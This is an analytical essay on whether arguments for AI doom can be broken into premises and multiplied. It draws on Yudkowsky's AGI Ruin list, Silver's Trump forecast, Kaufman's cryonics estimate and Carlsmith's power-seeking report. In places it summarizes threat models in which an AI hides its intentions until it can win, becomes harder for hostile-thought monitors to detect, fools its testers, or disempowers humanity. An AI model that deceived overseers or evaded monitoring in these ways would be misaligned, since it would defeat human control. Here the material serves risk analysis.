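# Can the case for near-certain AI doom be divided into separate assumptions?

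## The 2022 list and what it means to divide a case into assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He and several colleagues there hold that superhuman AI, if built soon and with anything like present methods, would almost certainly kill everyone. Many other researchers worry about extinction from AI but don't think it is close to certain. Since about 2015, people on both sides have tried to locate the disagreement by dividing the case for doom into premises, stages, or probabilities to multiply together. The pessimists (Yudkowsky and the MIRI writers who share his view) have often answered that these divisions misrepresent the case. Critics reply that this answer makes the pessimists' view impossible to test.

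The case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least human ability across most intellectual work, and alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, or at least nothing catastrophic. MIRI's short version has two steps: people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous. MIRI traces the danger to three sources. First, high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI is not kind by default (orthogonality). Second, almost any goal gives an AI reasons to collect resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until it can win, so it can destroy people without hating them (instrumental convergence). Third, there are deep technical obstacles to aiming an AI smarter than its makers at the right goals.

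### Forty-three items

Yudkowsky (2022) gave the long version of the case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted on June 5 of that year on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place. This "2022 list" has 43 numbered items in three groups. In items 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can avoid it by solving an easier version. In items 10 to 36, the technical core, he argues that good behavior learned on safe tasks may not carry over to dangerous ones, that training an AI on a goal does not make it hold that goal, that nobody can read an AI's thoughts well enough to check them, and that several popular safety schemes fail. Items 37 to 43 are about the people working on AI safety, a field that he thinks is making no real progress and has no plan.

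Item 3, for example, is about what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time an AI able to kill everyone is running. Engineers normally learn from failure, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it, and he says that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from this. In item 7, he denies that any pivotal act is easy enough for an AI too weak to be dangerous. A pivotal act is his term for a deed that stops everyone else from building the AGI that destroys the world. Item 27 is about monitoring. If engineers build a detector for hostile thoughts and train the AI until it detects none, some of that training makes the thoughts less hostile and some makes them harder to detect.

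Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* by saying that he has several times failed to produce a well-organized list of reasons why AGI will kill you. He explains that readers have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable and want different "obviously key points" addressed first, and that some get loudly upset when he starts with something else. He is not particularly happy with the "poorly organized list of individual rants" he publishes instead, but the alternative was publishing nothing.

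Yudkowsky is complaining here about the order of presentation, because no single order suits every reader. He would have that problem even if the case had clear premises. He asserts neither that the argument has no structure nor that it is too unified to divide.

Before the list, he makes three preliminary remarks, numbered −3 to −1, that matter more for the logic. In the first, he assumes that readers already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence, and he refers anyone who doubts them to another introduction. So two of the main assumptions are not among the 43 items. A reader who posts as ESRogs disagreed with this remark most, doubting that the two ideas would matter for the AIs people will build.

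Yudkowsky then sets a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI that carries out some world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who can get the risk of killing everybody below near-certainty can probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. He seems to expect few cases in between, which matters when people ask him for middling probabilities. He also says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, and that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He claims that they are not on course to solve it in time and on the first critical try.

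### Missing a flight

A conjunctive argument needs all its conditions to hold, while a disjunctive argument needs only one. For example, a woman has a flight to catch, and her brother thinks she will miss it because the train won't run, she won't find a taxi, and the plane will leave on time. His argument is conjunctive because it needs all three to be true. Her sister also thinks she will miss it, because she may oversleep, forget her passport, or get stuck at security. This argument is disjunctive because any one of these would be enough. Adding a condition to the brother's argument can only make it less likely to hold, while adding a mishap to the sister's can only make it more likely. If each of the three mishaps has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

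The brother's argument calls for conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, written P(B|A). Say that overall there is a 20% chance that the train does not run (A), a 20% chance that she finds no taxi (B), and an 80% chance that the plane leaves on time (C). Multiplying these gives about 3%. But when the trains stop, every passenger wants a taxi, so P(B|A) might be 75%. And if a storm stopped the trains it may hold up the plane too, so that given A and B the chance of C drops to 60%. The chain rule takes all of this into account:

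P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

That is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.6, or 9%, nearly three times the first answer.

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. If the brother would drop his prediction on hearing that his sister has already booked a taxi, then whether she has booked one is a crux for him, but not for the other sister, who is worried about the passport. Whether a claim is a crux therefore depends on the person as much as on the argument, which is roughly the difficulty Yudkowsky describes in his preamble.

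### Three objections to dividing a case

In a comment on *AGI Ruin*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote that one could roughly read the list as "a set of 42 statements that need to be true" for humanity to be doomed, and that it seemed statistically unlikely that all of them were. (The list has 43 items, but the difference is unimportant here.) On this reading, if the 42 statements are independent and each is 95% likely, the chance that all are true is about 12%. If each is 99% likely, the chance is about 66%.

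Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the statements are not independent and do not all need to be true. They seemed to him "more disjunctive than conjunctive", since in many cases a single true statement raises the risk substantially even if many others are false. Krueger basically agreed, and was arguing only against extreme pessimism, meaning a probability of doom above roughly 99%.

Bensinger makes two separate points here. The first is that the parts are not independent, which is true of nearly any real argument. The chain rule does not assume independence, but it requires whoever divides the case to estimate the probability of each part given the parts before it. The second point is a doubt about whether anyone can really imagine the earlier parts being true before estimating the next. Failing to do so is part of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes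 an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying middling probabilities.

A more serious objection is that not every part is needed, because using conditional probabilities doesn't address it. The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed parts hold. If the conclusion can also come true some other way, the product is only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability. Suppose the traveler has a 10% chance of missing her flight even when her brother's story fails somewhere. The total is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.1, or about 18%, twice the 9% from his story alone. Someone who divides a case can answer the objection by adding a term like that, or by showing that the disputed part is necessary. The person who raises the objection should also describe the other way the conclusion could come true.

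Another objection is that numbers or cruxes attached to the parts mislead, even when the logic is sound. A statement short enough to grade may be much vaguer than the reasoning behind it, and two people can both give it 70% while meaning different things. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher and critic of the list, made a related complaint under *AGI Ruin*. He would not call the list overconfident, because that word suggests extreme probabilities on reasonable questions, and he thought the questions were unreasonable. If Turner is right, grading the items from 0 to 100% would produce nothing useful, whoever did the grading. A reader might say that this objection has no known general cure and is therefore easy to abuse, since anybody who dislikes the resulting numbers can raise it.

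### How the items hang together

Yudkowsky introduces his items as "different true things that could be said, to contradict various false things" that different people believe about why AGI would be survivable. Each item is therefore a rebuttal to someone's reason for hope, and he does not present the 43 items as premises leading to a conclusion.

The list therefore contains two kinds of item, and neither Krueger's reading nor Bensinger's quite fits all of it. Some items describe obstacles, and Bensinger is right about those. In item 4, Yudkowsky says that a time limit would be "terrifically humanity-threatening" even with unlimited safe retries, and that having only one try would be too, even with unlimited time. In item 16, he argues that training an AI toward a goal does not instil that goal, and he thinks this problem alone is enough to defeat entire categories of proposals. Other items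 rule out ways to avoid doom. If item 7 is false and a weak pivotal act exists, a safe AI could perform it, and people would no longer have to solve most of the later difficulties in a hurry. Krueger went on to dispute this item. Doom is nearly certain only if every such way out is ruled out, so this part of the case is conjunctive.

The items also depend on one another. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that several of them share the premise that an AI must perform a pivotal act far outside anything it met in training. He thought developers could instead deploy AI in small steps, using each system to help supervise the next. Yudkowsky replied by asking what the small steps would accomplish before Facebook's AI laboratory destroyed the world six months later. Item 11, on training, and item 30, on checking an AI's plans, both rest partly on item 7, the claim that no weak pivotal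 act exists. Giving items 11 and 30 separate probabilities without saying what is assumed about item 7 would repeat the mistake about the taxi.

When the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger criticized the list in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky replied that his "disorganized list sure wasn't complete" and invited him to name difficulties it left out. Hubinger named five. Yudkowsky urged him to write up many more, but said he had to some extent been looking for more central ones. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, agreed with nearly everything but wanted two "especially cruxy" claims stated explicitly. One was that, without drastic measures such as preventing the hostile AGI from being built, even an equally capable aligned AGI could not defend people against an AGI trying to kill them.

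He also expected the list to contain errors. In item 41 he says that some of his analysis is sure to be wrong, but that correcting the mistakes might not make the outlook any better. Since he expects some items to be false and is still this pessimistic, he cannot think that doom depends on all 43 being true. This is the best evidence for that in his own words, but he does not say which items his case could do without.

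Yudkowsky was also willing to argue about single items. When commenters suggested that people might check a plan that only an AI could devise, he told them in capital letters to name the actual weak pivotal act. One reader then proposed having an AI build engineering tools, which humans would test piece by piece and use to do the dangerous design work themselves. Yudkowsky said that he had needed more than five seconds to think about it and called that "a huge victory". He restated the proposal to check that he had understood it, and did not object that the reader had taken item 30 out of context.

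Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, suggested that many items follow from a few deeper points, and imagined a shorter version that would set out these "core points" first and derive the particular failures from them. Yudkowsky comes closest to this in item 41, where he says that reading the document cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that what counts is the ability to write it from scratch. But he is describing the skill needed to write the list, which leaves open how its parts connect.

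Tidier versions followed. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from April 2023, has ten points, because its author found the original relatively long and too focused on specific technical problems. A May 2023 post that links to *AGI Ruin* is titled "An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin". MIRI later published an edited version of the original list, without the apology. The two steps and three sources of danger come from its new opening, which includes orthogonality and instrumental convergence, two ideas Yudkowsky had left outside the list.

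This kind of rewriting can change the claims. Yudkowsky had written that the first developers of AGI "must execute" a pivotal act. A reader who wanted something shorter and better organized wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, and a commenter urged its author to cut the section on pivotal acts because it was unsuitable for executives and generals. The author kept the section because it was a key part of the original essay, but toned it down. The commenter had quoted the heading as "We need an AGI" for this purpose, and the author changed it to "We might need an AGI". The weaker claim allows for Schulman's small steps as an alternative.

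## Nate Silver's six stages and the objection to multiplying probabilities

The multiple-stage fallacy got its name from a dispute about an election forecast. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article that listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, names the stages as free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation, and endgame. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and those six chances multiply to 1/64, or a little under 2%.

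By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. With two left, Silver's method implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5), but betting on prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky wrote a Facebook post about the gap, an example of a mistake he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the error of rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, and Yudkowsky complained that people use the warning against it to make any event look improbable. Pessimists have since made the same complaint about estimates of AI risk built from five or six premises, and critics have made it about the pessimists' own lists of obstacles.

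### Three faults

Yudkowsky's first objection is that Silver failed to use conditional probabilities. He guesses that for stage five, Silver pictured the candidate he considered weak that August trying to collect delegates the following spring, rather than a candidate who had already got through four stages.

A jar of jelly beans shows how large this error can get. The beans are all red, all green or all blue, and each color is equally likely. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ that 100 beans drawn from the jar are all blue. The correct chance is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, every later bean is certain to be blue. The correct calculation also multiplies 100 probabilities (1/3 × 1 × 1 × …), but each one after the first is conditional on the earlier beans being blue.

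Something similar can happen in an election, though less tidily than with the jar. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a one in three chance that Trump is a strong candidate who passes any given stage 90% of the time, and a two in three chance that he is a weak one who passes 30% of the time. In August, his chance of passing each stage, taken alone, is 50%, because 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. Yet his chance of passing all six is 1/3 × 0.9⁶ + 2/3 × 0.3⁶, or about 18%. If he passes the first four, he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is then about 79%. Someone could therefore agree with Silver that each stage, taken alone, was 50% likely and still reject his 2% estimate.

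Yudkowsky adds that Silver surely knew the rule, but that knowing it isn't enough. People who imagine being surprised four times change their minds less than people who have actually been surprised four times. Yudkowsky wonders whether this is a kind of reverse hindsight bias, but doesn't claim to have an explanation.

The second fault is ignoring other routes to the outcome. In his post, Yudkowsky says this doesn't seem to have mattered much in Silver's case. The Arbital entry, however, uses Trump as an example, because he won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he never had to survive a convention fight in the sixth. This example could equally illustrate the first fault. Once a candidate has a clear majority of delegates, his chance of getting through the convention is close to 100%, and a forecaster who used that figure instead of 50% would not have needed to mention another route.

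The third fault is a tendency to choose middling probabilities. Someone who won't go above 80% on any of ten steps can't give any outcome more than about 11%. Adding steps lowers that limit, which tempts a motivated skeptic to list more of them. Yudkowsky points out that the market's 74% must have meant something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. (The Arbital entry reverses these two figures. The market price fixes only their product.) Without the market, he says, such numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had learned that things people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time.

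One commenter on the post thought this was the wrong worry, because people are overconfident much more often than underconfident. Another replied that the method leads to overconfidence. Both can be right, because cautious estimates for the parts multiply into an extreme estimate for the whole. Giving each of the six stages a 50% chance, for example, leaves the nomination with a chance of about 2%.

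Yudkowsky advised giving up the method, writing, "From beginning to end, I've never used this style of reasoning." That advice goes further than the three faults he identified. The chain rule is a theorem, and he uses it himself when he splits 74% into 90% and 80%. The faults are all in what people put into the rule or leave out of it. Giving up the method makes sense only if people can't supply good enough inputs even after being warned, and whether they can is an empirical question.

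### What went wrong with the forecast

The market price shows less of Silver's error than it seems to. With his 50% for each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together, Trump's chance in August 2015 comes to 1/16 × 0.74, or about 4.6%. If that is still far too low, the rest of the error is in the first four stages, which the March price can't be used to check. Yudkowsky himself allows that a low starting probability might not have been crazy. The 74% also depended on how Trump had won, including his delegate count and the state of his rivals. If he had barely survived the first four stages, the price would presumably have been lower.

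Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a problem that was visible before anybody voted. Each of the 17 candidates had to pass stages such as keeping attention, withstanding scrutiny and winning early states. If each candidate had a 50% chance at each of the six stages, their chances of winning would add up to 17/64, or about 27%, when the total should be nearly 100%. Equal chances would be about 6% each, and Trump was leading in the polls. Silver could have replied that Trump's rivals had better odds than his at most stages. That would remove the contradiction, but Silver would then have needed a reason to rate the leader in the polls below the average candidate.

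Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam argue that the main fault in multiplying the probabilities is that the stages are linked. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage also helps him win the next, and each win creates momentum. They say that nobody knows how strong these links are and that their strength can "completely dominate" the result. If each of the six stages has a 50% probability, the combined probability is 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if passing one guarantees passing the rest. A forecaster can therefore conclude little from the individual probabilities without some assumption about the links.

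According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver instead said that the biggest problem was the lack of a formal statistical model. He and his colleagues had turned their "subjective odds" into percentages, which made the odds look more precise than they were. In remarks reprinted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted that the early forecasts were overconfident, but noted that a single event is a poor basis for judging a probabilistic forecast. He also hadn't kept to his own formula. In early January 2016, before Iowa had voted, at least four stages lay ahead, so a 50% chance at each would have given Trump 6% at most, but Silver was giving him 12 or 13%.

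The Princeton election analyst Sam Wang (2016) argued in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond the data. He was also unimpressed by Silver's later view that 10 to 12% would have been a reasonable starting figure, which he thought was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to keep some credibility. If Wang is right, Silver would probably have named a low number even without dividing the question into stages. That makes the most famous example of the multiple-stage fallacy rather weak. It shows that 50% was a bad conditional probability for the last two stages, but not that a forecaster who skipped the stages would have done better.

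### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

The last example in Yudkowsky's post, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011). Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, and Kaufman was deciding whether to spend about $300 a year on it. People he had asked put the chance of revival anywhere from one in two to less than one in a million, without giving reasons. He decided he would need odds of at least 1 in 33, then listed about 30 things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to nobody wanting to run him as a computer simulation, and gave each a probability.

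Yudkowsky said the list committed the first two faults at length and invited the third. Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote to the original. For example, his figure for his cryonics company going out of business was the chance of that happening given that society had not collapsed. He had also considered other routes and found them negligible. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%, for instance, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He accepted part of the point about middling numbers, since his first version had so many entries for "other" problems that those alone came to a 75% chance of failure, though he had fixed this in a later version. He also conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen all the earlier steps succeed, which he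 called "a real downside".

A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky applied that last point to Kaufman's numbers, which gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would both go well. If they did, the commenter argued, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful. In that case someone would also be more likely to develop revival technology, and most of Kaufman's later chances of failure should come down. This is a better criticism than Yudkowsky's because the commenter specifies which numbers should change and in which direction.

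Others objected to the label. One asked whether the fallacy is dividing an event into stages or making the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. If it is making the mistakes, the critic has to find them in the estimate, and this commenter thought that in Kaufman's case the critic had merely pointed to the many stages instead of giving an argument. The footnote supports the commenter on the first charge.

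In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman describes a bus ride on which he and five others answered the 24 questions on his list, each conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. They disagreed most about whether the current freezing process fails to preserve something it needs to.

| Person | Chance that freezing preserves too little | Overall chance of failure | Odds of success |
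| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly | 0% | 35% | 1:2 |
| Jim | 35% | 80% | 1:5 |
| Mick | 15% | 89% | 1:9 |
| Julia | 60% | 96% | 1:23 |
| Ben | 33% | 98% | 1:44 |
| Jeff (Kaufman) | 95% | nearly 100% | 1:1500 |

Kelly went through 24 stages and still got a 65% chance of success, which requires an average of about 98% per stage. A long list of stages doesn't produce a low total if the probability given to each one is high enough. The exercise also showed one place where Kelly and Kaufman disagreed. Kaufman had become much more pessimistic about freezing after reading a neuroscientist's comment that it irretrievably destroys information at the synapses, and his answer to that question alone makes his total 20 times lower than Kelly's. Their totals differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, so the other 23 questions account for a factor of almost 50.

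Yudkowsky also objected to this version. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he called it a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick", because people assign a higher total probability to failure when it is divided into more kinds. He said he could make success sound almost certain by grouping the failures together and splitting up the ways to succeed. A reader replied that it would be interesting to see someone do that.

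### Does splitting a question help?

A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research project on forecasting, who recalled breaking a prediction into stages as a method the top forecasters there "would use all the time." That is one person's memory, and it doesn't show whether those forecasters would have scored worse without stages. Kaufman's example is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates how many people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for each step. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can often measure how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, which gives it conditional rates, whereas nobody can measure such rates for an event that happens once.

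Researchers have run experiments on splitting, mostly with quantities. For example, one can estimate how much coffee a country drinks by multiplying its population by the cups per person and the size of a cup. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected splitting to help only when the answer is an extreme number that people are very unsure about. They first reanalyzed two published studies, in which splitting improved accuracy on nine such problems but not on six others. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates across 10 problems, and splitting again helped where the values were extreme and uncertain.

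It isn't clear how far this carries over to a chain of probabilities. In the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts. If three of six parts are 20% too low and the other three are 25% too high, the errors cancel, but if all six are 20% too low, the product is about a quarter of what it should be. The first and third faults Yudkowsky describes produce correlated errors when the true conditional probabilities are high, because both then lower the estimate for every stage.

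The work closest to his "unpacking" charge is *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. *Support Theory* proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes". One explanation is that people take the mention of heart disease as a hint from the researcher. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though the digit couldn't be a hint.

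According to the theory, listing the alternatives to an event makes people think the event less likely. Silver's stages list six ways for Trump to lose, and Kaufman lists about 30 ways for cryonics to fail, so both should produce lower numbers than a direct question would. This is good evidence that the form of the question matters, but it doesn't show that the lower number is too low. Someone who had forgotten half the obstacles until reading a list of them ought to lower their estimate. Kaufman defends the method similarly, saying that it makes people think through the steps.

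A forecaster who names a single number instead of using stages can also give a different answer depending on whether the question is about doom or about avoiding it. Support theory implies that the probabilities people give to an event and to its opposite add up to 100%, but people's answers often break this rule. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, sets out to extend the theory for this reason, and reports experiments in which the totals fell both above and below 100%.

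None of these experiments scores both staged and direct forecasts of one-off events against what happened. In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), the LessWrong user aront defends, with 75% confidence, the common claim that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low in practice, but acknowledges having seen no good data on it. According to aront, neglected routes to a conclusion matter less than people think, because when a conclusion comes true, the listed premises usually have too. aront sees a larger problem in forecasters underestimating how closely the stages are linked, even when they try to condition each stage on the earlier ones.

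Part of the reason is that a general hunch, such as a belief that powerful incentives usually win, can shape someone's estimates at several stages. When they imagine an early stage going the other way, they revise that one prediction but not the hunch. The other part is that people tend to calculate these products because they disagree with someone about the outcome. If stage after stage goes the other person's way, that is evidence for that person's whole view, including the parts they don't understand. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to do the same with Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for each trade were unrelated.

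The essay supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements that turn out to be true, the inductor's confidence in the next one approaches certainty, even when the statements are logically independent. But the theorem describes the long run and gives no figure for a case with six stages. The trader also has an advantage over the forecaster, because the trader has actually lost money three days in a row. In August 2015, Silver would have had to work out how much he would trust the people who believed in Trump if they turned out to be right four times in a row.

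## Carlsmith's six premises and a five-stage estimate of 2025

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the staged method to AI risk, knowing that Yudkowsky had called it a fallacy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that by 2070 people lose control of advanced AI systems and these systems permanently take power from humanity. He cared less about the exact number than about making the argument clear enough for people to disagree with particular parts of it.

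Carlsmith has in mind what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He gives each of his six premises a probability assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

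| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
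| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith thinks premise 2 could fail because narrow, specialized systems that don't plan may do most of the work people want done. On premise 3, a badly aligned system might fool its testers, but only if it has a particular pattern of incentives and nobody catches it, and he expects developers to be looking. On premise 4, he expects smaller accidents to come first and frighten people into caution. He adds that a $1 trillion disaster could still leave people in control, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

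Carlsmith also reviews the faults that Yudkowsky found in Silver's forecast and accepts that one applies to his own estimate. A catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, for example if somebody builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity despite having no strong incentive to, so his product is a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't trust the number much. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he revised.

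To check whether the number of stages affected his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He assigned 65% to feasibility, as before, 35% to alignment being much harder than building something that only looks safe, and 20% to the resulting systems catastrophically disempowering humanity. Multiplied together, these give 4.6%, slightly less than the six-premise version.

### Soares and the pull toward 1/2ⁿ

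Nate Soares of MIRI replied in detail in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that AGI would take longer than he expected.

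Then he tried the six-premise version, guessing that it would come out lower. His quick figures were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He took the eight-point drop as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the multiple-stage fallacy, and said that his real probability was higher than either result.

Soares suspected that the 5% was mostly a product of the format. Someone who splits a conclusion into n steps that must all hold, and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, tends to give each step about 50%, which makes the combined probability about 1/2ⁿ. That is 1/64, or about 1.6%, for six steps and 1/8, or 12.5%, for three. He pointed out that 5% lies between these two figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

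The match with the geometric mean is probably a coincidence, because Carlsmith got about 5% from both the three-premise and six-premise versions and didn't average them. If the premises in each version were equally probable, he would need about 61% for each of the six or about 36% for each of the three to reach his totals. Had he kept choosing numbers around 61%, the shorter version would have given him 23%. This is some evidence against the charge, but not much, since Carlsmith says that he tried to keep his versions consistent and had grown used to thinking in six premises. A better test would be to give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

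Soares also argued that the conditional probabilities should rise at later stages. His reason was that the future usually surprises people, so if events follow the first one or two stages that someone named in advance, the reasoning behind those stages was probably at least partly right. The later probabilities should eventually get so close to 1 that splitting the claim into more stages would barely lower the total. He explained Silver's error about Trump in the same way.

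### Which side gets the "ands"

Carlsmith had also reworded his premises as ways in which things would turn out fine: APS systems aren't feasible (35%), there are no strong incentives to build them (20%), alignment isn't much harder (60%), and so on. The chance that at least one of the six holds is about 95%. He reworded them because people may feel that skepticism is more virtuous, and so put low probabilities on whatever claims they are shown.

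Soares thought this changed the wording but not the structure. Doom still required all six things to go wrong, so any one of them going right was enough for safety. Someone who gives 50% to each of n ways of being safe will get a 1 − 1/2ⁿ chance of safety, which is 7/8 for three ways and 63/64 for six. Soares was therefore not reassured by seeing a conjunctive 5% chance of doom restated as a disjunctive 95% chance of safety.

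He wanted a list of things that survival needs. His example was that for humanity to make it to 2070, people need at least 20 years to prepare, *and* a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, *and* a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent about it. Somebody trying to be properly uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. Then:

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225

In Soares's example, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of doom is 77.5%. He said these weren't his own numbers; he wanted to show what happens when survival, rather than doom, requires several conditions to all hold.

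For example, someone who answers 50% to every question will arrive at a 12.5% chance of doom if given three conditions for doom, but an 87.5% chance of doom if given three conditions for survival. Both can't be right, so either some of the 50% answers are wrong or one of the lists includes conditions that aren't necessary. Soares recommended making both lists and reconciling them, which is more useful advice than Yudkowsky's suggestion to give up the method.

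Carlsmith found the idea helpful but thought the example's result depended on whether humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when at least one is missing. The chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, and the chance of doom drops from 77.5% to 54%. Pessimists object that doom can come about in ways Carlsmith's premises leave out, and the same kind of objection applies equally to a list of conditions for survival.

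Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, raised a related worry in a comment on the report. A 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". The world looked to him like one where the disaster happens unless something changes, and he asked what evidence would have raised the estimate much above 6%. An estimate that sounds cautious in a list of alarming premises can sound overconfident when restated as a forecast of safety. Bensinger thought that people in the field had been too ready to publish low estimates.

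The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, had a more specific reason for thinking that it should have listed the conditions for avoiding catastrophe instead of the conditions for catastrophe. In strategy board games, he wrote, players think about win conditions, the positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, a win condition would be a state of the world in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system or set of systems is to take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. With made-up numbers, if each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, far above the 10% a reader would get by considering only one developer.

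Carlsmith answered that focusing on win conditions would be too broad, because it would bring in misuse of well-aligned AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent them. That seems right, but it doesn't require new premises, since a reader can consider the number of developers when estimating premise 4. Lifland's own numbers on the six premises come to 30%, and he predicted 35 to 40% for all existential catastrophes involving AI, including those that don't fit the premises.

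### Making the shared cause a premise

Carlsmith defended staged arguments mainly because some claims really do have many parts. His example is the claim that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing this ought to split it up and multiply the probabilities of the parts, so a rule against long lists of premises would be as bad as a rule in favor of them. He thought it takes a kind of taste to find how many "ands" an argument contains and present exactly that many. Three seemed to him close to the minimum for AI risk, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

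When several premises depend on the same thing, Carlsmith recommended making that thing a premise itself. For Trump, that means estimating how likely he is to be a very effective campaigner, and also counting the cases where he wins without being one. This handles linked stages better than telling people to try harder to imagine the earlier stages, because the forecaster has to write the link down, where others can dispute it.

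The shared cause is less clear for AI. Carlsmith suggested fast or concentrated progress in AI, general incompetence in how civilization responds, and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". The last was his best candidate for linking premises that have little physical connection. For instance, how easy alignment is has no obvious effect on when AGI arrives, but if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about one, that is a reason to trust him more about the other. Carlsmith also offered a two-step version of the whole argument, consisting of AGI by 2070 and the probability that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about what happens next.

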